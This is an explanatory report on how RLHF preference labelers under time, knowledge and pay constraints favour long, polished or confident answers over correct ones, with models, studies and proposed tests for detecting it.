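# How annotation conditions push preference labelers toward surface cues

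## What a preference label records and where it is used

A preference label records which of two AI answers to a prompt a rater judged better. Raters are also called labelers or annotators. AI companies collect preference labels to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Correctness is normally part of what makes an answer "better". But checking it takes time, knowledge and effort, while anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and confidently worded. Working conditions partly determine whether a rater judges correctness or these surface features.

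Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" Answer A is "About 70 °C (158 °F)." Answer B is "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest. At 8,849 metres the air pressure is only about a third of its value at sea level, so water molecules escape from the liquid more easily and boiling begins at a lower temperature. This is why food takes so much longer to cook at high camps." Everything in B is right except the number the question asked for. Water boils at 85 °C at roughly 4,500 metres, about half the height of Everest. A rater who doesn't know this will find no sign of the mistake in the text, and B has an explanation that A lacks. If the rater picks B, the dataset records B as preferred to A.

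In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. For a question about coping with stress, the correct answer recommended exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep. A version with minor errors recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation with John Zen, a professional GPT-4 had invented. Wu and Aji concluded that human judges generally do not check facts thoroughly unless an error is glaring.

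### What is in the record

A preference dataset records very little about how raters made each choice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an analyst typically has the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater ID. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. So if one rater looks up a boiling point given in the answers and another only skims them, their labels are recorded in the same way and get the same weight in training.

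Training data tends to omit even how strongly the rater preferred one response. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, describes the scales in use. Early work on Claude used eight points and no tie, which forced raters to lean one way. Other interfaces have five points with "about the same" in the middle. In practice, almost everyone then reduces the judgment to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

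Using such rows to measure quality assumes that each person has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that pooling many labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who set out these assumptions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think they hold reasonably well where one answer is clearly better. They think the assumptions hold less well under time pressure, or when the criterion is a word like "helpful", which one rater reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In two datasets they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their main concern is judgments about values, where a rater may have no settled view to report. The Everest question, by contrast, has a right answer whatever anyone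 prefers, so the only doubt is whether the rater found it.

### How labels train a model

In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses. They then use preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a numerical score to any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

The link between labels and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

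P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. If raters chose B over A in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting lead for B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

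This procedure doesn't separate the reasons for a choice. As Lambert points out, one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the rater's psychology and the interface. A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on features that recur across many pairs. If longer answers win more often than their correctness warrants, scoring length higher improves the model's fit to the labels. Length is also easy to extract from the text, whereas marking down "85 °C" requires knowing the right figure.

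In the last stage developers maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the ideal case the solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another cancels Z(x). What remains is a simple rule: if the score difference between two answers moves by Δr, their relative odds change by a factor of exp(Δr/λ).

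Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use that rule to trace how a small labeling error affects the output. Suppose raters would split evenly between a plain answer and a polished one, but a fifth of the labels come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the polished one. The polished answer's share of the whole dataset then rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score difference moves by ln(0.53/0.47), about 0.12. The odds of the polished answer rise by only 13% if λ is 1, but more than triple if λ is 0.1.

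These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis about raters under psychological strain but reports no experiment, and the size of any such effect in a real system is unknown. But the same algebra applies to any condition that pushes raters in one direction. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors that fall on both sides, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share.

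Shared conditions also make a workforce less informative than its headcount suggests. In the same paper's worked case, 1,000 raters sit in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. They carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. (No one has measured that correlation for RLHF work directly.)

Optimizing too hard for an imperfect score creates another problem. In synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall. Related forms of this over-optimization can also occur in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

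Evaluations turn preference labels into scores with much the same mathematics. Public leaderboards have ranked models by Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so 400 Elo points correspond to a reward difference of about 2.3. A bias among raters affects a model's rank even if no one trains on the votes. Companies also sell such evaluations. According to Lambert, the leaderboard company Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses.

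When a program can check the result, as with a final answer in mathematics or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward correctness automatically, without raters. Lambert describes preferences as what people rely on when there is no right answer, and his example is a choice between two poems about a goldfish. Most requests involve both taste and fact. An explanation of a tax rule has a tone, which is a matter of taste, and claims, which are true or false. Raters therefore tend to get the material that software cannot check, and much of it is hard for people to check too.

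### Surface cues and verification cost

A surface cue is a property of an answer that a rater can see without checking its content. The usual ones are length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone. Verification difficulty is the time, knowledge and effort a rater needs to find out whether an answer is correct. It depends on the rater as well as the answer. For example, a mountaineer may reject an answer of 85 °C on sight, while most people would have to look it up.

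To check a factual claim, a rater has to notice it, find a source, decide whether to trust the source, and compare the two. This takes about a minute for a single boiling point. But Answer B also makes claims about altitude, air pressure and cooking, and a careful rater would check those too. Extra length makes an answer look more thorough, and it also makes the answer take longer to verify.

A program takes longer to judge. The rater reads the code, runs it on ordinary and unusual inputs, checks whether it ignores any part of the request, and then repeats this for the second program. In Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), two contractors on a project comparing code from two models said each task took about an hour and paid $280. That hour included writing the prompt, and some submissions needed further rounds of approval at Snorkel, the data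 company that ran the project.

Most of the work in judging a summary is reading the original document, which the rater may be tempted to skip. The rater has to check that the original supports each statement in the summary, and also look for important points the summary leaves out, which rereading the summary won't reveal.

The expert raters whom Wu and Aji hired took about 20 minutes for ten comparisons, or two minutes for each pair of answers of 50 to 100 words each. This gives some idea of the low end of labeling time, because the questions were deliberately easy. Wu and Aji had dropped coding, mathematics and estimation questions from their source list because the answers take extra effort to evaluate.

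### When a cue is a problem

Readers can have good reasons to want a longer or clearer answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Wu and Aji included level of detail in their scoring criteria, and detailed answers tend to be longer, so some preference for longer answers was to be expected in their results.

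This report therefore treats a surface cue as a problem only when a rater who was asked to judge correctness relies on the cue instead. Choosing answer B for its explanation would have been sensible if B had given 70 °C. Because B gave 85 °C, choosing it was a failure, provided that the instructions asked for a correct answer.

Some cases fall in between. In an example from Lambert, a rater compares "Paris." with a longer answer, which adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. Both answers name the right city. Whether the date matters, and whether the rater should have checked it, depends on what the organizer asked for. A correlation between length and winning is not enough to settle such cases, because it doesn't separate raters who valued the detail from raters who never checked it.

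### What an organizer decides, and who does the work

Whoever runs a labeling project decides whom to hire, how long to allow for each comparison, how to pay, what the instructions say, what form the judgment takes, what aids to supply and how to monitor the results.

A 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic shows several of these decisions. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the researchers hired mainly US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with others, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data would be about as cost-effective as a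 smaller set with more checking. In the same year, OpenAI instead gave its labelers pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

Such decisions are made together. A company that hires doctors will probably also pay them more and give them more time, so comparing two finished datasets cannot show which decision caused a difference between them. Outsiders also rarely see the details. Lambert reports that the buyer and vendor agree on the instructions after signing a contract, and that normally no one outside the lab reads them.

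Human comparison was still part of AI development in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists preference selection first among the tasks of workers the company engages through data work platforms. OpenAI includes information from human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6 but does not itemize the trainers' tasks.

The workforce now includes many professionals. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes startups that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI answers. One of them, Mercor, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 per person per day, but the total covers several kinds of data work,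 and the share spent on comparing answers is not public. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who label in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

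## Why raters fall back on length, polish and confidence

A rater can submit a label without checking anything, just as a survey respondent can tick a box without much thought. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that when the best possible answer would take substantial mental effort, some respondents settle for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Some search their memory only partly or one-sidedly, and others don't search it at all. They may take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever statement they are shown, or give very different things the same rating. An earlier report, *Satisficing*, links the quality of survey answers to the respondent's ability and motivation and to the burden of the survey.

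In a labeling task, a rater looking for a good-enough response might pick the answer on the left, or the longer of the two. Showing the answers in random order cancels out a habit of picking the left-hand one but not a habit of picking the longer one, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

### Two ways of judging a text

Research on persuasion helps explain why length and polish attract people who aren't checking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people decide whether to believe a message by assessing its arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule from past experience, such as "experts are usually right". Such rules save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to assess the arguments when a wrong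 judgment would matter to them. In a later chapter, Chaiken counted surface and structural features of the message among the cues that these rules use.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain that systematic processing requires both the desire to be right and the ability to think carefully, which includes having enough knowledge and time. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, likewise hold that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability may have to rely on simple cues. A conscientious rater who knows no chemistry may therefore judge a chemistry answer by surface cues, much as a chemist who didn't care about the task would.

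Chaiken tested the role of motivation on 207 students. Each read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal. Some students expected to discuss the proposal at a later session, and the others expected to discuss something else. Among students who expected a different topic, the likable administrator shifted opinions by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.18. Among those who expected to discuss the proposal, the shifts were 2.48 and 1.88, a difference that could easily be chance. These students responded to the number of arguments instead, and they spent longer reading. But the evidence for a difference between the two groups was weak. Tests of whether the expected topic changed the effect of likability or of argument count gave p-values of about 0.25.

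Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, reported that readers were swayed by the quality of the arguments when a proposal affected them personally, and by the expertise of its source when it didn't. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, readers with little at stake agreed more with a proposal backed by nine arguments than by three, largely regardless of how good the arguments were.

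Chaiken's involved students were persuaded by six arguments presumably because they had read them, whereas Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved readers responded to the number of arguments itself. A rater who prefers the longer of two answers could likewise be responding to its content or only to its length.

A confident tone probably influences raters the way an expert source does. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), when the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility affected attitudes, regardless of how strong the arguments were. A chatbot's answer usually has no named expert behind it, but it can sound as if an expert wrote it, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported fewer errors in assertively worded answers. The 1994 paper also argues that a cue can bias careful reading. If that holds for labeling, some raters who do check will judge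 the answer that sounds authoritative less strictly.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged the idea that persuasion has two qualitatively different routes, but on either view, people with little time, knowledge or motivation will rely on whatever is easiest to take in.

### An experiment on length

The early experiment closest to the labeling problem varied length while keeping the arguments the same. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985), 120 psychology students first had two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment, then two more to list things they had done about it. The researchers used the length of these lists as a measure of knowledge and divided the students into three groups accordingly.

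One to two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a supposed biology graduate gave three arguments against preservation. In the strong version he cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and in the weak version he cited people such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Each version came in two lengths, with arguments averaging about 160 words or about half that. The extra words added detail but essentially no new information, and readers in a pretest had rated the long and short wordings about equally strong.

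The table shows the students' average opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their earlier opinions. Higher numbers are closer to the speaker's position.

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

The longer wording moved opinions among the students who knew least by 1.3 points when the arguments were strong and by 1.7 points when they were weak. It moved opinions by less than 0.2 points among the students who knew most, for whom strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by more than a point.

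The students who knew little still noticed the difference in quality. When asked to rate the arguments, they scored the strong ones at about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones at about 6.4, much as the other students did. But their overall opinions didn't follow those ratings. So an overall verdict can leave out a flaw that the reader has already seen.

The study is limited as evidence about raters. The effect of length was statistically significant within the low-knowledge group, but the difference between the groups was not (p < 0.17). Wood and colleagues measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about the knowledgeable students may explain the result. The students also gave opinions about a policy and had no fact to look up, whereas a rater sees two answers side by side and is told to find the better one. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but the size of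 the effect may be quite different in labeling.

### Xing's attention model

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the same behavior with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between two answers, meaning the difference a rater would find after taking in everything relevant and applying the criterion the organizer intended. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the first answer. Then

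log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + β × Δ, or equivalently p = σ(η + βΔ).

The attention multiplier β (beta) measures how strongly the true difference affects the choice. The default term η (eta) is a pull toward one answer that doesn't depend on its quality. This pull can come from length, format or position on the screen. If β is 1 and η is 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much information to take in, given the effort it requires. Suppose a rater gains something from choosing well and spends effort κ on each unit of information behind the choice. The rater who best balances the two follows a logistic rule in which β equals 1/κ. If information takes twice as much effort, the same difference in quality counts half as much. The default comes from how often the rater would pick each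 answer on average, before looking at the evidence for this pair. On this account, skimming is rational for the rater whenever checking takes more effort than a right label is worth.

For example, if a correct answer is better than its rival by 2 and the rival's polish has a pull of 0.8, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 2β − 0.8.

With full attention, β = 1, the log-odds are 1.2 and the correct answer wins 77% of the labels. At β = 0.2, the log-odds are −0.4 and it wins only 40%. Lowering β reduces only the weight of the true difference; the answers and the appeal of the polish stay the same. A reward model that fits the 40% exactly will score the wrong answer 0.4 higher than the correct one. The break-even point is β = 0.4, where the weighted difference equals the appeal of the polish.

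At β = 0.2, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of a 40% share more precise, which makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Raters who flip a coin

A common way to think about poor labels is as random noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, formalized this in a model they used to study monitoring and bonus contracts. A rater treats each pair either carefully or carelessly. Careful labels follow the true preference probabilities, and careless ones are coin flips. If c is the share of careful labels and p the probability that a careful label favors the correct answer, the correct answer's overall share is

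½ + c × (p − ½).

(Liu and colleagues use the letter η for this share of careful labels, which has nothing to do with Xing's default term.)

Suppose careful raters choose the correct answer 77% of the time, as in the example above, but only 30% of the labels are careful and the rest are coin flips. The correct answer still wins 58% of the labels. Coin flips pull that share toward 50% but not below it, so enough labels will identify the better answer as long as some are careful and careful raters are right more often than not.

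The two models therefore give opposite advice about what to do with poor raters. The table compares them, assuming that the labels are independent.

| Raters | Share of labels for the correct answer | Chance it wins a majority of 11 labels | Chance it wins a majority of 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (β = 1) | 77% | 98% | over 99% |
| 30% attentive, the rest flip a coin | 58% | 71% | 95% |
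| All inattentive and drawn to polish (β = 0.2) | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Real projects probably contain both kinds of failure. Someone clicking at random fits the coin-flip model, whereas Wood and colleagues' low-knowledge readers, who moved consistently toward the longer text, fit Xing's model. Liu and colleagues also assume that the chance of a careful label is the same for every pair. This is convenient for their purpose but seems unlikely when some comparisons take seconds and others take an hour, because raters have the most reason to skip checking when it takes longest.

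### Close answers and hidden differences

Raters may split almost evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden".

Two sound explanations of the same tax rule might differ in quality by 0.2. If raters read both with full attention (β = 1) and have no default, they prefer the better one 55% of the time. Suppose instead that one explanation contains an error that would cost the reader money, so the true difference Δ is 2, but finding the error takes an hour with the tax code and β is only 0.1. Then βΔ is again 0.2, and raters again prefer the better answer 55% of the time. A standard reward model will treat the two pairs alike and learn almost nothing from either. This does little harm in the first case but a lot in the second, where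 the difference it misses is a costly error.

The ambiguity goes further once η can vary as well. Suppose the correct answer gets 40% of a very large number of labels, so the log-odds are −0.4. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The rival really is better by 0.4, and raters judged without a default (Δ = −0.4, β = 1, η = 0).
- The answers are equally good, and raters liked the rival's formatting (Δ = 0, η = −0.4, any β).
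- The correct answer is better by 2, but raters gave the difference little attention and liked the rival's polish (Δ = 2, β = 0.2, η = −0.8).

Xing proves in general that for any set of quality scores and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. This is because the labels for a pair determine only the sum η + βΔ, and an analyst cannot recover η, β and Δ from that sum without further assumptions. A larger reward model has the same problem, as does one with a Bayesian prior.

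Information from outside the labels can narrow the possibilities. If the organizer knows which answer is correct, the sign of Δ is known. If two groups of raters who are otherwise alike label the same pairs under different deadlines, any difference in their choices must come from β or η.

### Why low attention is expensive

Even without a pull toward the wrong answer (η = 0), low attention sharply increases the number of labels a project needs. When βΔ is small, the better answer's share of the labels is close to ½ + βΔ/4, so halving β halves its lead over an even split.

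The sampling error in that share is about 1/(2√n) for n labels. To keep the lead at twice the sampling error, an organizer needs

βΔ/4 = 1/√n, which gives n = 16 / (β²Δ²).

For a true difference of 2, that comes to 100 labels at β = 0.2 and 400 at β = 0.1. Halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n. Xing derives a lower bound of the same 1/β² form for any statistical method, and a related bound for recovering a whole set of quality scores. Learning is limited by the total information that raters attended to, so a few well-checked comparisons can be more informative than many quick ones.

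Because the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of β, paying for more attention can also save money. If a change in working conditions doubled β but tripled the cost per label, the project would need a quarter as many labels, and the total cost would fall by 25%. This calculation still assumes that η is zero. In the earlier example with a pull of 0.8 toward the wrong answer, no number of labels at β = 0.2 would be enough.

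Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. In an example from Xing, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons gives the middle answer a score of 1.11, the best answer 0.98 and the worst 0. Because the model gives each answer a single score, the middle answer's frequent wins over the worst raise its score above the best answer's.

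### Evidence from Chatbot Arena and a visual task

In that example, the best answer leads the middle one by 0.4 in log-odds, and the middle one leads the worst by 2.0. The best should therefore lead the worst by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4. No set of scores can reproduce all three leads. Xing looked for the same kind of mismatch in public votes from Chatbot Arena.

The dataset has 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any single set of scores. When votes were simulated from a single set of scores, chance produced a mismatch of 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The mismatch in the real votes is probably not due to chance (p = 0.008), but it is small. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened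 the result to p = 0.06.

Xing says this is consistent with uneven attention but could have other explanations. The votes pool many people and prompts, so if one model is better at code and another at essays, their results can be inconsistent even when every voter pays full attention.

The test would also miss the simplest kind of surface bias, a stable preference for long answers. Suppose each answer gets a fixed bonus for its length, whatever it is compared with. Its fitted score is then β times its true quality plus the bonus, and the log-odds still add up perfectly, so the test would find no mismatch.

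Xing's other evidence comes from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters set the angles, the true difference is known for every trial, and β can be estimated for each participant. β varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time gave some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

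These results may not carry over to labeling. When people compare the angles of two bars, everyone can see the angles, and a quick choice usually means an easy one. A rater, though, may choose quickly because the better answer is obvious or because the polished answer looked fine and the rater never checked it. Labeling platforms typically record decision times, according to Xing, but researchers would also need known answers to tell these cases apart.

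The model also has a broader limit because it is what economists call a reduced form, which describes behavior without explaining how it comes about. β combines the effects of attention, effort and skill. Xing did not vary any working conditions, so the paper does not estimate how more time, higher pay or expert raters would change β.

A change in conditions may also change η. The worked example holds the pull of polish at 0.8 while attention falls, but the effect of length almost disappeared among the most knowledgeable students in Wood and colleagues' study. It looks as if the default was weaker for these students, rather than equally strong but outweighed by better judgment. The theory behind Xing's formula also makes the default depend partly on how hard it is to acquire information. The example therefore shows what can happen when attention drops, but the actual numbers for any labeling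 project are unknown.

### Conditions that many raters share

Raters on the same project often share a deadline, pay scheme and instructions. If one of these weakens their attention, it will probably affect many of them at once. Raters who all tend to favor the polished answer will agree with one another, so an agreement check will make their labels look reliable.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that psychological strain could work this way. They hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to favor answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them without conditions, and put off practical advice. The effect should be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness and close to zero for factual questions. In Xing's terms, η would shift toward the validating answer for everyone under the same strain.

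Raters who move between content moderation and preference work for the same vendor may carry strain from content moderation with them. Preference work can also expose raters to disturbing material directly, since some prompts concern abuse, violence or self-harm.

The hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little of it covers people who compare answers. The paper predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to such content, but only companies with records on individual raters could check this. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. It would establish whether their measures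 of emotional style work, but could not show whether raters caused a difference in style. They suggest testing that with controlled studies of raters under neutral and induced-stress conditions, which would need ethical review.

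## How to test whether raters check answers

Ordinary preference labels can't be used to tell whether raters checked anything because, as Xing proved, the same labels fit many combinations of answer quality, rater attention and the pull of raters' defaults. An organizer can narrow the possibilities by planting an error in a correct answer without changing its style, changing an answer's style without changing its content, or using questions with known right answers.

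Many studies instead look for correlations in existing ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language predicted the ratings at least as well as text-based measures of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. But a program cannot tell from the text alone whether an answer is factual, so factuality may have predicted ratings weakly only because it was measured poorly. Longer answers may also have contained more of what people wanted.

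Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had a better measure of accuracy in *Preferred, Not Safer*. On the platform they used, clinicians made 26,804 choices between AI answers and also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than the accuracy and harmlessness scores did. But completeness is hardly a surface cue in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. The same clinicians also made the choices and gave the scores, so an error they overlooked would affect neither the choices nor the scores.

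### Planting errors

The simplest test takes a correct answer and changes one fact. In the Everest example, an organizer could write the long explanation once with 70 °C and once with 85 °C and leave every other word alone. Length, tone and formatting are then identical, so a rater can identify the correct version only by knowing or checking the number. (The invented professional John Zen in Wu and Aji's study was a planted error.)

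If a share d of raters find the error and the others guess, the share who choose the correct version is

d + (1 − d)/2.

A result of 70% therefore means that about 40% found the error, and 50% means that nobody did.

When raters judge one answer at a time, the organizer also needs to count false alarms, because a rater who rejects everything will catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organizer plants. The experts rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognized that the AI's were wrong.

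Showing raters two versions of an answer that differ in a single number makes the test too easy, because they can see where to look. Pairing the altered answer with an independently written one is more realistic, but the two will then also differ in style. Either way, if a rater misses the error, you can't tell whether they didn't check or checked and couldn't find it.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. BUMP, an earlier test set, uses only errors written by people, because model-written errors turned out to be systematically different. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a check in which two evaluators compared errors planted by an AI pipeline with errors planted by a human expert, on 20 questions and without knowing which was which. The AI's errors were no worse than the expert's within a margin the researchers had set in advance, but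 only narrowly. This is reassuring about the pipeline, but it doesn't show that planted errors resemble models' own mistakes, because the expert's errors were planted too.

### Comparing labels with an answer key

An organizer with an answer key can count how often raters choose the correct answer in existing pairs, but high accuracy doesn't prove that they checked. If the longer answer is correct in 68% of the pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one will score 68%.

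*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges that compared answers to questions about images. The judges scored above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, as one would expect if they mostly chose the more informative answer.

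The same paper measures length bias by splitting the pairs:

length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

Someone who always picks the longer answer scores 100 points, and someone who ignores length should score about zero. The formula works just as well for human raters. But if the correct answer tends to be longer on easy questions and shorter on hard ones, even raters who ignore length will look biased. An answer key also limits the test to questions with settled answers, and a mistake in the key will count against the raters who were right.

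### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied which errors lower the overall score that people give an answer. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error:

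- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers kept the groups separate because looking for particular errors can change the overall score a person gives.

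The study then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates how much each kind of error lowers the score and sets the weakest effects to zero. Six of the ten kinds had some effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four kinds were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of the texts, so the study could not establish whether raters care about them.

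The pattern fits the idea that raters respond to what they can see with little effort. Refusals are easy to recognize, and the people who marked errors agreed closely about them (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about factual errors (0.64), which take effort to check.

But the low weight for factual errors has other possible causes. Crowdworkers also marked the errors, and the next experiment suggests that they missed most of the factual ones. The regression treats a text with an unnoticed error as error-free, which pulls the estimated weight toward zero, as do false alarms. The people giving overall scores also weren't told to put correctness first, so some may have noticed a small mistake and decided it didn't matter.

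### Assertive and cautious answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the model instructions that the raters never saw. One was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Two more were to use very simple or very complex language. The model also wrote a baseline set of answers without any of these instructions.

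Five models produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, a second marked seven of the ten kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The three authors checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of outputs with errors, excluding refusals.

| Tone instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
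|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors while the authors marked more. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 22. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers, who marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones. The authors marked errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones.

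Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, since nearly all the raters in the first experiment had passed attention checks. The instructions told the error markers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That leaves little time to look up several claims in two answers.

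The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% wrong answers could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with about 50 to 60 checked answers for each tone, so they would be about 6 and 14 wrong answers. The authors also knew what the experiment was testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

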